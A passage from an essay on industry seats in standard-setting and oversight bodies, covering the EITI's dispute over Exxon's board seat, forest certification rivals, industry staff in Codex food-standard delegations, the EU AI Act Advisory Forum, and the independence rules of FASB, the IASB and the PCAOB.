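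In 2020, when the SEC was writing a replacement rule, Matthew Gobush, a government relations executive at Exxon, was an alternate on the EITI board. Accounting Today's *Exxon faces eviction from global tax transparency group* reports that he attended five meetings with the SEC alongside lobbyists from the Petroleum Institute and the US Chamber of Commerce, and that the record of one meeting listed him as a representative of the Institute. Both lobby groups wanted the SEC to publish only anonymous, aggregated figures, whereas the EITI favours figures for each company and project. The final rule, published that December, largely gave the lobby groups what they wanted, although three oil and mining companies, BP, BHP and TotalEnergies, had urged the SEC to adopt something closer to the EITI's approach.

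Publish What You Pay US, part of a coalition of campaign groups that had backed the EITI since 2003, filed a complaint in February 2021 asking the board to remove Gobush. Exxon answered that the complaint lacked merit, that its staff had attended the meetings only on the company's behalf, and that its board member "faithfully represents the company".

The board's civil society members replied, in a statement on the website of the Kazakh association Echo, that the articles oblige the board to act in the EITI's best interests. They said that for more than a decade US oil companies had enjoyed the reputation of belonging to a transparency initiative while lobbying against transparency laws. They also quoted a previous chair as calling it "unprecedented" that supporting companies had consciously decided not to report under the US programme.

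Exxon and the campaigners disagreed about what a board seat is for. A balanced board seats people because they represent an interest, then asks them to put the organisation first. Exxon could say that its board member was representing an interest, as he was chosen to do, while the campaigners could say that he was failing to put the organisation first.

The board met on 30 June 2021. Helen Clark, the EITI's chair at the time and a former prime minister of New Zealand, said in a statement published by EITI that the board had always operated by consensus and had not reached it on removal, and that she considered the complaint closed. She did not say who had objected. Under the voting rule in the current articles, removal would have needed two of the six company votes, which may have been possible because the companies were split over the SEC rule. But a vote would have ended the custom of deciding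 by consensus, which reassures each side that it will not be outvoted.

Publish What You Pay suspended its participation and, according to Bloomberg's *Exxon Rift Prompts Advocacy Group to Leave Tax Rules Alliance*, described the EITI as "possibly captured by companies". The case is mixed on Carpenter and Moss's test. The lobbying was deliberate and aimed at weaker disclosure, but it weakened an American regulation and left the EITI's own Standard unchanged. Within the EITI, the company's allies or the custom of consensus protected its seat.

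### New Expectations and a contested election

The complaint did have effects. About 30% of supporting companies had neither published their payments in countries outside the EITI nor explained why. The civil society members had demanded each company's results, and the EITI published them in September 2021. Exxon and Chevron, which both had board seats, had failed the assessment, according to The Star's *Exxon, Chevron conceal payments to some governments* (2021).

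In February 2022 the board tightened the Expectations. Menard and Mulé (2022), in *EITI makes progress on holding companies accountable, but will it work?*, welcomed the clearer duty to publish payments by project but listed four loopholes. Companies had to declare support for the Standard but were not explicitly barred from lobbying against it. They could avoid disclosure by saying it was not feasible. Companies that failed to meet the Expectations would only be encouraged to do so. And the company constituency promised to consider compliant companies first when it nominated board members, but did not bar the others. Menard and Mulé work for Oxfam, which had campaigned for stronger rules, but the text of the Expectations supports all four points.

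The last loophole mattered in 2023, when the companies nominated Exxon again. Oxfam America said in *Oxfam will oppose any EITI Board that includes ExxonMobil* that Exxon was the only company nominee that did not publish its payments by project. Members could only accept or reject the whole list of nominees, including the countries' and campaigners' own candidates. Oxfam and Publish What You Pay US urged members to walk out and break the quorum, according to Argus Media's *NGOs want Exxon off transparency group board* (2023), but the members elected the board anyway. The EITI published its new assessment of the companies on 13 June, the last day of the two-day meeting, which was too late to inform the nominations.

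EITI's *The Board approved the plan for the third assessment of company progress* (2025) scheduled the assessment's publication for three months before the members met for the next election. EITI's *Assessment of Company Expectations 2025/26* (2026) found that Exxon now met the Expectation on payments by project and partly met the one on publishing contracts. Exxon still failed the Expectation on purchases of oil and gas from governments, saying disclosure was infeasible because the data were complex and commercially sensitive.

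Transparency International Australia's *Are supporting companies meeting the expectations of the EITI?* (2024) noted that Exxon had earlier refused to publish by project on grounds of "competitive disadvantage". The first reports under the SEC's rule came due in 2024, so Exxon now had a legal duty to publish, and its change of position may not be a late success for the campaigners. Exxon prepared its report under that rule, which allows companies to combine payments more freely than the EITI does. The EITI's staff noted that definitions of a project vary between jurisdictions and did not verify whether the breakdown was adequate everywhere. Exxon may therefore have met the Expectation partly by following the weaker American rule.

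Members elected a new board for 2026–2029 in October 2026. The outgoing board had nominated Maria van der Hoeven, a former Dutch minister and head of the International Energy Agency, to succeed Clark. She had also held a board role at TotalEnergies, according to Leadership (2025). The articles do not bar a chair with industry ties, although the chair decides whether a deadlocked board will vote.

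### Whether the EITI has reduced corruption

Research on the EITI's results is mixed. Benjamin Sovacool and colleagues, in *Energy Governance, Transnational Rules, and the Resource Curse* (2016), followed the first 16 countries to comply fully with the EITI's rules. They used eight measures, including corruption, the rule of law, foreign investment and income per head. On most measures, the countries did no better after joining than before, or no better than other countries. But Elissaios Papyrakis and colleagues, in *Corruption and the Extractive Industries Transparency Initiative* (2017), found that membership offered mineral-rich countries some protection against corruption, which tends to worsen over time in such countries.

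Governments choose whether to join the EITI, and those that do may already be planning other reforms or trying to repair a bad reputation, so neither comparison isolates its effect. Indices of perceived corruption also change slowly. Siri Aas Rustad, Philippe Le Billon and Päivi Lujala reviewed earlier evaluations in *Has the Extractive Industries Transparency Initiative been a success?* (2017) and concluded that the EITI had done well at spreading a norm of disclosure, but that evidence of wider development benefits was weak.

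None of these studies tests the effect of a balanced board, which would require a comparison with a similar initiative that has no companies on its board. No such initiative exists. The Standard has become more demanding while companies have held board seats, and since 2021 it has required countries to publish new extraction contracts. This record shows that company seats don't necessarily prevent a standard from becoming stricter, but it doesn't show how strict a board without companies would have made the Standard, or how many companies would have followed it.

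### The Forest Stewardship Council and its rivals

Forestry is a better comparison, because labels with different governance compete for the same forests. Environmental groups, timber traders and others founded the Forest Stewardship Council (FSC) in 1993 to certify well-managed forests. At first it limited economic interests to a quarter of the votes. Since 1996 its members have belonged to an environmental, a social or an economic chamber, each with a third of the votes, and each chamber splits its votes equally between members from the global North and South. Allied Tube's tactic would fail here, because if 200 timber companies joined, the economic chamber would still have a third of the votes and each existing company would have a smaller share of them.

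The main US trade association for forest and paper companies launched an alternative to the FSC, the Sustainable Forestry Initiative, in the mid-1990s, and European forest owners founded another, now called the Programme for the Endorsement of Forest Certification, in 1999. Benjamin Cashore, Graeme Auld and Deanna Newsom compared the FSC's approach with the industry's in *Governing Through Markets* (2004). The FSC tended to prescribe what foresters must and must not do, while the industry programmes began with flexible requirements about planning and procedure, which are easier to meet.

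Later comparisons mostly agree. In *Comparing Sustainable Forest Management Certifications Standards* (2011), Clark and Kozar reviewed 35 publications that compared the FSC with the US industry label and a Canadian standard. The FSC was strongest on ecological and social criteria, and the other two on forest productivity and the economic survival of firms. But most of the analyses compared the wording of the standards, and only one relied on data from forests.

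Studies of forest outcomes have been less favorable to the FSC. In a 2018 study of Mexico, Allen Blackman and colleagues could not detect any effect of FSC certification on deforestation. That same year, Laura Villalobos and colleagues found that certification under either the FSC or its rival had made no clear difference to how small private owners in Sweden protected their forests. A stricter standard may change little if the owners who sign up already comply, or if auditors are lenient.

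This is still some of the best evidence that limiting an industry's votes goes with stricter wording, but it does not prove that the chambers caused the difference. Environmental groups wanted a demanding label and designed both its rules and its governance, so their aims could explain both. Competition between labels also affected the texts. Christine Overdevest argued in *Comparing forest certification schemes* (2010) that public comparisons by campaigners pushed the industry labels to add requirements such as independent audits. A balanced body may thus have made an industry-run one stricter. Competition also puts pressure on the FSC to loosen its rules, because a company that finds them too demanding can take its forests to another label.

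### Equal seats and unequal power

MSI Integrity, a non-profit that spent a decade studying multi-stakeholder bodies, made the most sweeping case against the model in *Not Fit-for-Purpose* (2020). It examined 40 international initiatives that set standards for companies on human rights and related matters, and concluded that they had not protected people from abuse. It found them useful for dialogue and learning, but said no one should rely on them to hold companies to account.

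Part of its objection is about who fills the non-industry seats. Only 13% of the initiatives had people from the affected populations, such as farm workers or villagers near a mine, on their governing bodies. Professional campaign groups usually spoke for them. These groups have few staff and compete for grants, while a large company can assign lawyers and technical specialists to every working group. The EITI tries to narrow this gap by paying for travel, interpretation and communications for civil society board members from poorer countries (eight people, according to its 2024 manual). This helps them take part in meetings, but it does not pay for the research they would need to challenge an oil company's argument that disclosure is infeasible.

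A voluntary initiative depends on companies, so the threat that they will leave affects what others dare to propose. Campaigners can threaten to take away the initiative's credibility by leaving, but they would then lose their access. In the EITI, Publish What You Pay's departure helped to bring about tighter Expectations but did not remove Exxon. By the following term, EITI listed the president of the coalition's Mauritanian branch as a board member.

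MSI Integrity's evidence is stronger on how these bodies work than on what would have happened without them, because it had no comparison group. Where governments will not legislate, a weak initiative may be the only option. Many of MSI Integrity's criticisms also concern poor monitoring and a lack of remedies, which reallocating seats would not fix.

Clothing brands and trade unions signed the Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh after the Rana Plaza factory building collapsed in 2013, killing more than 1,100 people. Brands and unions had the same number of seats on its steering committee, under a neutral chair from the International Labour Organization. The unions could also take a brand to binding arbitration, which is closer to what Ayres and Braithwaite had in mind. The unions used this power twice, and in one case the brand agreed in January 2018 to pay $2.3 million, mostly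 to make its suppliers' factories safe.

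## The case for a voice without a vote: food standards

Companies on a balanced board share in its decisions, and if the board works by consensus, they can block a decision. At the Codex Alimentarius Commission, which sets international food standards, only governments vote. Trade associations and campaign groups attend as observers, who can speak.

Supporters of this arrangement want to use the industry's knowledge without letting it block decisions. A committee that limits the protein in baby milk needs to know which recipes manufacturers use and how long it would take to change them. In a meeting, delegates can question a manufacturer's claim and a campaign group can dispute it. Governments then decide and, unlike trade associations, answer to parliaments, courts and voters for the result.

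For example, when Codex recently revised its standard for follow-up formula, a milk product for children over six months, industry groups warned that a sudden cut in the maximum protein level would disrupt trade. Countries responded by agreeing to a transition period, but they still lowered the limit for children under one from 5.5 to 3.0 grams per 100 kilocalories.

This argument assumes that governments know enough to judge what companies tell them, and that they are separate from those companies. The second assumption is doubtful at Codex, because governments can put company employees in their own delegations.

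### Who votes and who may attend

Two United Nations agencies, the Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) and the World Health Organization (WHO), jointly run the Codex Alimentarius Commission (Codex). *The Politics of Regulating Foods for Infants and Young Children* (Boatwright, Lawrence and colleagues, 2021) lists 188 countries and the EU as members, along with 236 observers. Under the Commission's Rules of Procedure, each member has one vote. On matters within the EU's competence, the EU can cast the votes of all its member states present, and those states then do not vote.

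Members must make every effort to adopt standards by consensus. They may vote only if that fails, and a simple majority of votes cast is then enough. An observer therefore has no formal veto. But the preference for consensus gives a determined government some power to delay a text, which gives observers a reason to find a government that shares their objection.

Observer status is open to international organisations, so a single manufacturer normally attends through a trade association. According to the Codex Alimentarius Commission, an organisation that already has official relations with FAO or WHO receives the status after filling in a form. The Codex secretariat and lawyers from FAO and WHO examine applications from other non-governmental organisations. An executive committee of member governments then makes a recommendation, and the heads of the two agencies decide.

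The Codex Alimentarius Commission's *Principles Concerning the Participation of International Non-Governmental Organizations* give two reasons for admitting observers: to obtain expert advice, and to let bodies that represent important sections of public opinion express their members' views. A trade association and a breastfeeding charity can both qualify. The Rules of Procedure do not limit how many observers may represent one interest, and Codex does not pay observers' expenses, so groups that can afford to attend have a larger voice.

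### Why a Codex text matters in a trade dispute

Codex standards are voluntary, but World Trade Organization (WTO) agreements have given them legal weight since 1995. The agreement on food safety and animal and plant health presumes that a national measure complies with trade law if it conforms to a Codex standard. A country may adopt stricter measures if it can justify them scientifically. Most labelling rules fall under the separate agreement on technical barriers to trade, which requires countries to base their regulations on international standards.

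The dispute over beef hormones shows how much can depend on a Codex vote. In 1995 Codex adopted residue limits for growth hormones in beef by 33 votes to 29, with seven abstentions. The United States and Canada challenged the EU's ban on beef produced with these hormones. In 1998 the WTO's Appellate Body confirmed that countries may aim for more protection than Codex provides, but it ruled against the EU because the ban did not rest on an adequate risk assessment. The United States later imposed retaliatory tariffs on European goods worth about $117 million a year.

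The other dispute concerned an EU rule that only one species of fish could be sold as sardines. Peru, which exported a different species, relied on a Codex standard that allowed names such as "Peruvian sardines". Peru won in 2002, and the Appellate Body held that an international standard can count under the agreement on technical barriers even if the standard-setting body adopted it without consensus.

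The WTO's hormones ruling left room for countries to set stricter rules than Codex standards, so Boatwright and colleagues overstate the law when they argue that it has in effect turned those standards from a minimum into a maximum. Their claim may be closer to the truth for poor countries that cannot pay for their own risk assessments or a long legal dispute. Many such countries copy Codex standards word for word, so a company that persuades Codex to drop a requirement may avoid it in dozens of countries at once.

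### Company staff inside national delegations

Each Codex member sends one representative, who may bring alternates and advisers. Advisers may speak if the chair allows it, and an alternate or adviser who stands in for the representative may vote. The Rules of Procedure contain no provision on who employs these people. Under the rules, even an adviser is eligible to chair the Commission if the head of the delegation agrees.

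A food company can take part in two ways. Its trade association can attend as an observer, and its own employee can join a country's delegation, see that country's negotiating position and help write it. The observer rule does not apply to an employee on a national delegation.

Codex publishes the names and employers of people who attend its meetings. At the nutrition committee's sessions from 2009 to 2019, Nestlé employees sat in the Swiss, German, Kenyan, New Zealand and Australian delegations, and Danone employees sat in the French, Dutch, Thai and Chinese delegations. Both companies make infant formula, and both also belonged to national associations within International Special Dietary Foods Industries, the trade body that represented formula makers as an observer.

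Delegates know whose interests a trade association represents, so they can discount its argument for a weaker limit accordingly. When a government makes the same argument, other delegates cannot tell whether it reflects the health ministry's judgement, the country's interest in exports or a draft that a company supplied, because governments do not have to publish how they arrived at their positions.

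### Counting the delegates

Boatwright and colleagues counted everyone listed in the reports of the nutrition committee's five annual meetings from 2015 to 2019 and sorted them by employer. *Understanding the Politics of Food Regulation and Public Health* (2024) applied a similar method to the labelling committee's work from 2016 to 2023 on front-of-pack nutrition labels, the symbols or warnings that show shoppers whether a food is healthy.

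| Share of participants | Follow-up formula, 2015–2019 | Front-of-pack labels, 2016–2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Industry, among national delegates | 28.5% | 16.1% |
| Ministries other than health, among national delegates | 37.2% | 59.8% |
| Industry, among observers | 70.8% | 84.2% |
| Civil society, among observers | 13.8% | 12.2% |

In the formula meetings, health ministries supplied 21.9% of national delegates and civil society 1.1%, or between two and three people a year. The number of industry delegates rose from 55 in 2015 to 71 in 2019. At least four delegations consisted of one person, who worked for the food industry. Boatwright and colleagues also write that 74 countries sent delegations in which industry supplied at least half the members. Since only about 68 delegations attended each year, the 74 are more likely delegations counted across all five meetings.

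These figures show that companies were present, often in large numbers, but not that they had influence. Thirty observers from one trade association have no more votes than one observer, and a single adviser whom a minister trusts may have more influence than all thirty. Most national delegates still came from governments.

### Whether the industry got the text it wanted

For the formula standard, Boatwright and colleagues also read the meeting reports and written comments on the three most disputed subjects, and compared what each side had asked for with what the committee had agreed by the end of 2019.

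The industry did best on labelling. Manufacturers often give infant formula and the products for older children similar names and packaging, so that advertising for one promotes the other. WHO calls this cross-promotion and issued guidance against it in 2016, partly because many countries ban advertising for infant formula itself. The committee at first agreed to prohibit all cross-promotion on labels. The United States objected that Codex had no definition of the term and that the ban could create barriers to trade. The EU, Argentina, New Zealand and the formula makers' association called the ban too prescriptive.

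In 2019 Codex's labelling committee also noted the missing definition, and Australia proposed other wording. Eleven delegations that had supported the ban, including Mali, Kenya and Norway, then agreed "in the spirit of compromise" to drop the term, which would have tied the standard to WHO's guidance. But the committee kept a prohibition on cross-promotional images, text, statements and numbers for the product aimed at children aged six to twelve months, so the ban's opponents won only part of the dispute.

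The formula makers' association wanted a minimum of 1.65 grams of protein per 100 kilocalories, and the committee chose 1.8. The association also wanted to let manufacturers justify lower levels with "scientifically substantiated" evidence, which could have included their own research. The committee instead required a clinical evaluation by national or regional authorities. Companies disagreed, however. Dairy producers favoured more protein, which milk supplies, so the higher minimum suited them.

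The health side did best on sugar. For children aged one to three, the committee banned added sucrose and fructose and set a carbohydrate limit of 12.5 grams per 100 kilocalories, although several exporting countries and an industry group had sought 14. For the younger group, the committee allowed 14 grams and permitted some sucrose or fructose "if needed", although a WHO representative had argued that this wording contradicted WHO's advice on sugar.

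The industry got some of what it asked for and lost several important points. Even where the final text matches an industry request, the study cannot show that the request led to the wording. Boatwright and colleagues say it is unclear who influenced the delegations that changed their minds on cross-promotion. Kenya had objected to the practice in a year when its delegation included industry people.

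Their lists do allow a rough test of whether delegations that include company employees take more company-friendly positions. In the labelling dispute, 15 of the 22 delegations with an industry member argued the commercial side at some point, compared with 8 of the 20 without one. These counts exclude Nepal and Tanzania, which are listed as having only civil society delegates. The gap is large, but exporting countries are more likely to bring company staff and more likely to defend trade. The EU had no industry delegates and still often took the commercial side. Removing company employees would not have changed the interests of governments whose economies depend on selling milk powder.

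The evidence on front-of-pack labels is thinner. *Understanding the Politics of Food Regulation and Public Health* reports that commercial participants preferred positive messages such as "low in salt" to warnings such as "high in sugar", and sought exemptions for products including sports foods and baby foods. Public health groups wanted simpler labels that would not confuse shoppers. These findings show who attended and what they wanted, but not that the committee adopted industry wording. A stronger study would compare drafts with dated comments to check whether each change first appeared in a company's submission or a government's.

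### The defence of Codex and the slow pace of reform

Codex can answer much of the criticism by pointing to its rules. It asks countries to send, as far as possible, specialists active in the committee's field, and many food scientists work for companies. The Commission meets in public unless it decides otherwise, and its reports can include minority views on request. A company employee in a delegation is, at least formally, advising a government that remains responsible for the country's position, and citizens can object if their government takes bad advice.

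Codex is also meant both to protect consumers' health and to ease trade through common standards. A trade ministry at a Codex meeting is therefore doing part of the job governments gave the organisation. This makes capture difficult to prove on Carpenter and Moss's test, which requires defining the public interest and showing that policy has shifted away from it. For example, a higher sugar limit may be bad for health but still be a compromise that elected governments knowingly chose.

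The weakness in this defence is that citizens can hold a government to account only if they know what it argued and who advised it. Participant lists show participants' employers but not who wrote a country's comments. When a country's only delegate works for the industry, the formal chain of responsibility means little because nobody else from that country is in the room to give instructions.

Boatwright and colleagues mainly recommend counterbalancing industry with more people from health ministries and more money for poorer countries and civil society. Codex has a trust fund to help developing countries take part, but in its first twelve years it raised only $18 million of the $40 million it sought. More health delegates would improve the debate without depriving it of technical knowledge, but a company employee who speaks for a state would still have a conflict of interest.

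The latest reforms did not include a direct rule on such conflicts. The Codex Alimentarius Commission's *Procedural Manual 31st Edition* (2026) lists the changes that followed the Commission's forty-eighth session, including revised procedures for drafting standards and running committees. The only change listed for observer organisations is a new heading, which clarifies that an existing clause covers all of them, whatever their status with FAO or WHO. Leprêtre, writing on a law firm's blog, reports that Codex's Committee on General Principles had endorsed changes on these organisations' participation along with the other amendments. None of the listed changes restricts whom a government may put in its delegation.

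A modest rule could require that a public official hold each country's vote, and that company advisers declare who pays them and which comments they helped to draft. Codex would still have the advisers' expertise. Governments may resist even this, because it would let an international body restrict their choice of delegates, and a small country might have no official to send. Governments have accepted stricter limits on contact with the tobacco industry, but they regard food companies as suppliers of something people need.

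### The EU AI Act's Advisory Forum

The EU has given AI companies an advisory role through its Advisory Forum. The Forum advises the European Commission and the AI Board, on which EU governments sit, but cannot adopt or block rules. The Commission appoints the members. Membership must be balanced between commercial and non-commercial interests, and within the commercial group between small firms and others, according to the Commission's *Article 67* page. Codex also denies industry a vote, but it does not have to balance the interests represented.

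The Forum may prepare opinions when the Commission or the Board asks for them. Its strongest formal role concerns standards. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Advisory Forum* (2026), the Commission must consult it when preparing a request for harmonised standards or drafting common specifications, which are technical rules the Commission can adopt itself. The three European standards organisations and the EU's agencies for fundamental rights and cybersecurity have permanent seats. A company whose advice the Commission ignores may still be able to shape the details by helping to draft the standards.

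In June 2026 the Commission appointed the Forum and a separate Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts (*AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support*, 2026). The Forum has 174 members, chosen from more than 700 applications, according to the European Commission. They include the digital rights group Open Future (2026) and a computer scientist from the Politecnico di Milano. Robert Kilian, who represents the German AI Association, is also chief legal officer of the legal AI company Noxtua, so a company executive again holds a trade association's seat.

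Another member, EcoVadis, which rates companies' supply chains, announced through TMCnet (2026) that its role gave it "a direct voice" in turning the law into technical requirements. This captures why a company would want a seat, but it makes the Forum sound more powerful than it is.

Civil society groups question whether the Forum's membership is balanced. In *Four things to know about the EU AI Act Advisory Forum* (2026), the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law, which has a seat, counted 36 members from registered non-profits, about a fifth of the 174. The rest may not all represent commercial interests, because the Forum also includes academics. Some of the 36 may not be independent of industry, since trade associations can also be non-profits. Judging the balance would require sorting all the members by whom they represent and who funds them.

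The Forum also started late. Applications closed in September 2025, and seven months later the digital rights network EDRi complained that the Commission had still not created it (*The EU AI Office must prioritise setting up the Advisory Forum*). The EU was then debating the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the AI Act. EDRi said the Commission had discussed the amendments with a small group of mostly industry representatives, without robustly consulting civil society. The Forum first met on 19 June 2026. Ten days later, EU governments formally adopted the amendments, which postponed the duties for high-risk AI systems until December 2027 or August 2028.

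At that first meeting, members discussed how they would work together, and the Commission presented a draft code on labelling AI-generated content. The Commission also asked for early comments on standards and on guidance for classifying high-risk systems, the Advertising Information Group's *AIG Newsletter 6 July 2026* (2026) reported. At the second meeting, on 16 November, members adopted rules of procedure, according to the European Commission's *The AI Act Advisory Forum holds its second meeting*. They elected two co-chairs: Laura Lázaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy and Technology Europe, for the non-commercial members, and Catarina Nunes Santos of the Portuguese analytics company Starkdata, for the commercial ones. They then split into groups to discuss either AI companions or AI agents. The published accounts of the two meetings mention no formal opinion, and in November the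 Commission's AI Office was still presenting topics on which it might seek advice.

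## The case for members who have cut their ties: accounting standards and scientific panels

The trade associations at Codex and the companies on the AI Act's Advisory Forum know their industries well, but their representatives still work for those industries. A body can also recruit people from the industry and require them to leave it before they take their seats. An auditor who has spent twenty years watching companies overstate their profits knows which loose rules they will exploit, and she keeps that knowledge after she resigns. Once she has cut her ties to her old firm, the body can give her a vote without asking her to leave the room whenever it discusses her former clients.

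Requiring members to cut their ties to industry costs more than the alternatives, because people who give up a career need a salary. If companies fund those salaries voluntarily, the body comes to depend on its donors. The main accounting boards have had to deal with both problems.

### How the accounting boards separate members from firms

The US Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB) decides how American companies calculate the profits and debts they report. The SEC treats its standards as authoritative, so listed companies have to follow them. According to the SEC Historical Society, FASB replaced an earlier board in 1973 to settle doubts about its predecessor's independence. The earlier board's members were volunteers who kept full-time jobs in accounting firms or industry, so a partner in an audit firm could vote on rules that applied to his own clients.

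FASB's seven members work full time and can serve up to two five-year terms. FASB's *Rules of Procedure* (2011) describes conflict policies that restrict financial obligations between members and their former employers or clients, any understanding about a future job, and investments that could affect a member's judgement or appear to. According to Lugo's *FASB Chair Hopefuls Face a Conflicts Test Tougher Than Congress*, finalists may have to list everything they own and sell some of it, including shares in individual companies, before their first day. Most end up holding broad funds.

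Companies can still put their case to FASB, which invites comments on its proposals and has an advisory council of at least 20 people, including investors, auditors and people from companies. No profession may dominate the council. Industry can therefore comment and advise without voting, much as at Codex, but FASB's voting members have no outside employer to please.

The International Accounting Standards Board (IASB), whose standards apply to listed companies in well over 100 countries, has a similar design but looser rules. Its constitution, as amended in 2021, provided for 14 members, up to three of them part-time. Full-time members had to leave their jobs with no right to return, which ruled out secondments. Part-time members could keep other work. Lugo reports that the IASB generally relies on disclosure and recusal to handle members' personal finances, whereas FASB requires members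 to sell investments.

| | FASB | IASB | PCAOB (US audit regulator) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | 7, full time | 14 under the 2021 constitution, up to 3 part-time | 5, full time |
| Who appoints them | Trustees | Trustees | SEC |
| Limit on professional background | None fixed by number | None fixed by number | Exactly 2 current or former certified accountants |
| Main income | Levy on listed companies | National contributions, accounting firms, sales and licences | Levy on listed companies and securities dealers |

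The trustees who choose the members could let the industry regain influence. At FASB's parent foundation, a majority of trustees must come from outside the accounting firms, according to the SEC Historical Society. Some professional and business organisations used to appoint trustees directly. In 2008 the trustees gave themselves the final say on appointments, as the foundation's president recalled in *From the President's Desk*, so they now choose their own successors. Trustees also control the voting rule. In 1990, after company finance executives complained about the pace of new standards, the trustees raised the majority FASB needed from four votes to five, which allowed three members to block a standard. They returned to four in 2002.

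The trustees still look for industry experience when they fill seats on FASB. Its current chair, Richard Jones, is a former partner at the accounting firm EY. Hillary Salo, who was a partner at KPMG until 2020 and then spent four years on FASB's staff, will succeed him in July 2027 (Bramwell 2026, *Hillary Salo Tapped as Next FASB Chair*). For two seats that fall vacant on the same day, the trustees have advertised for a former senior partner of a large accounting firm and someone who has prepared a company's accounts. Neither advertisement requires a career in investing, although FASB's standards are meant chiefly to serve investors.

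### The levy that replaced donations

Until 2002, FASB relied on donations from companies and accounting firms and on sales of its publications. The risk in relying on donations became obvious that year, during investigations into Enron, an energy company that had collapsed after hiding its debts. In 2001 the trustees of FASB's international counterpart, the IASB, had asked Enron for $500,000 over five years. A Senate committee released an email in which Enron's auditor asked, on the company's behalf, whether such a gift would bring any access to the standard-setting process. The email shows that one prospective donor saw a gift as a possible way to buy access, though Enron never paid and the email does not show that other donors got anything for their money.

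Congress replaced the donations with a compulsory fee in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. Under the law as printed in govinfo's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade*, FASB sets its own budget and listed companies pay for it in proportion to their size:

company's fee = total due from companies × (company's average market value ÷ average market value of all companies that pay)

If companies owed FASB a total of $40 million, a company with 2% of their combined market value would owe $800,000, whether it had praised FASB's latest proposal or campaigned against it. The regulated industry still pays, but no company can pressure FASB by threatening to withhold its payment.

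The fees cannot exceed the budget, and Congress does not vote on the money each year. But the SEC reviews the fees and can object to other sources of income that might endanger FASB's independence, so the law moved some power over FASB from its donors to a government agency. The IASB lacks similar protection because no world government can impose a fee to fund it. Some countries collect a compulsory fee for it, and others rely on voluntary payments. The large accounting firms, whose clients use the standards, still contribute.

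### Two accountants and no more

Sarbanes-Oxley also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which writes the rules for auditing listed companies and inspects the firms that audit them. Until then the profession had largely overseen itself. According to govinfo, exactly two of the five board members must be, or have been, certified public accountants. If one of the two is the chair, that person must have been out of practice for at least five years.

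This rule sets both a minimum and a maximum, so the board always has some members who know how an audit works and a majority who never belonged to the profession. It also counts former accountants. Someone who retired from an audit firm ten years ago and has cut all ties still takes one of the two places. Congress in effect limited the number of members with a professional background, even when they have no financial stake in the profession. But the limit depends only on whether a member has held a licence, so a lawyer who had spent thirty years defending audit firms would qualify as an outsider.

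Board members may not hold any other job, and they may not receive payments from an accounting firm, apart from a fixed retirement pension. A fixed pension doesn't rise with the firm's profits, though a retired partner may still depend on the firm staying solvent to receive it. Members may not practise before the board for a year after leaving.

Recent events have tested the PCAOB's independence from government more than its independence from auditors. Ho (2026) reports in *SEC Names New PCAOB Chairman and Board Members, Marking Leadership Shift* that the SEC's chair, Paul Atkins, pushed out the PCAOB's chair in July 2025. In January 2026 the SEC appointed a new chair and three new members, and two existing members left before their terms ended. The requirement of good cause for removal is still in the statute, but the Supreme Court struck it down in 2010, so the SEC can remove members at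 will.

The new chair, Demetrios Logothetis, spent 40 years at EY and retired in 2019, so he meets the five-year test. Two other appointees are Mark Calabria, an economist, and Steven Laughton, a lawyer who had worked at the Treasury for more than 30 years (PCAOB, 2026). Laughton's term ran only to 24 October 2026, although members may stay until a successor arrives. The remaining appointee, the former credit union regulator Kyle Hauptman, took office in August (Umesh, 2026).

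Atkins promised "sensible, efficient oversight of auditors", and Ho expected a sharp turn from the previous board's ambitious rule-making and vigorous enforcement. In August, the PCAOB was planning to close its Office of the Investor Advocate within weeks (Cohn 2026, *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices*). Its 2027 budget is $350 million (Umesh 2026, *PCAOB approves five-year strategy and $350m budget for 2027*), down from about $400 million for 2025. A 2025 proposal in Congress to fold the PCAOB into the SEC failed (Journal of Accountancy, *Change at the top*).

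None of this breaks the two-accountant rule, and there is no sign that audit firms arranged it. An elected government is arguably entitled to change a regulator's direction. But a rule about members' former employers does not protect such a body from whoever appoints its members.

Atkins also praised the new members for accepting lower pay. That saves the companies money, but a board that bans outside income and pays less may attract mostly retired people and career officials. The problem could be worse for AI, because retired engineers' knowledge goes out of date quickly and working engineers may own shares in private companies that they cannot easily sell.

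### Stock options and the pressure from Congress

FASB's longest fight was over stock options, which give employees the right to buy shares later at a price set when the options are granted. Under a 1972 rule, companies had to report as an expense only the amount by which the share price exceeded that set price on the grant date. Most companies set the option price equal to the share price, so they could pay executives millions of dollars in options and report no expense.

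The 1972 rule valued such an option at zero, but it is clearly worth something. Suppose an employee may buy a $50 share for $50 at any time in the next five years. If the price rises to $90, she gains $40, and if it falls, she loses nothing. With an interest rate of 4%, no dividends and price swings typical of a technology company (an annual volatility of 40%), the standard Black-Scholes formula values this option at about $21.

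In June 1993 FASB proposed that companies deduct the estimated value of employee stock options from their profits. Technology companies, which relied on options to attract staff, led the opposition, and the large audit firms joined it. Their case was partly self-serving, but it had some merit. Employee options cannot be traded and often lapse when someone leaves, so a formula built for traded options may overstate their value. The critics also argued that the rule would harm start-ups. FASB received more than 1,700 letters about the proposal, most of them hostile.

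None of the companies had a vote at FASB, so they went to Congress. In May 1994 the Senate voted 88 to 9 for a nonbinding resolution urging FASB to drop the plan. Senator Joseph Lieberman also introduced a bill that would have required SEC approval for every new FASB standard, largely ending FASB's independence. The SEC's chair, Arthur Levitt, urged FASB to give way, and later called this his biggest mistake in the job. FASB's final standard, issued in 1995, encouraged companies to deduct the cost but allowed them to disclose it in a footnote instead, which almost all of them did. FASB admitted that the dispute had threatened the future of private standard-setting.

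FASB tried again in 2004. That July the House of Representatives voted 312 to 111 for a bill that would have limited the expense to options held by a company's five top executives and made companies value those options as if the share price never fluctuated. On that assumption, the $21 option above is worth about $9. The Senate did not take up the bill, and in December FASB issued a standard requiring companies to deduct the full estimated value.

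FASB's members had cut their ties before both disputes, so that can't explain why it lost the first and won the second. The levy introduced between the disputes gave FASB a secure income, but this would not have protected it from the threat it faced in 1994, which was legislation. The accounting scandals at Enron and elsewhere probably mattered more, because they made it embarrassing to defend flattering accounts. Hundreds of companies had also begun to deduct the cost of stock options voluntarily, and the IASB had already issued a rule requiring it.

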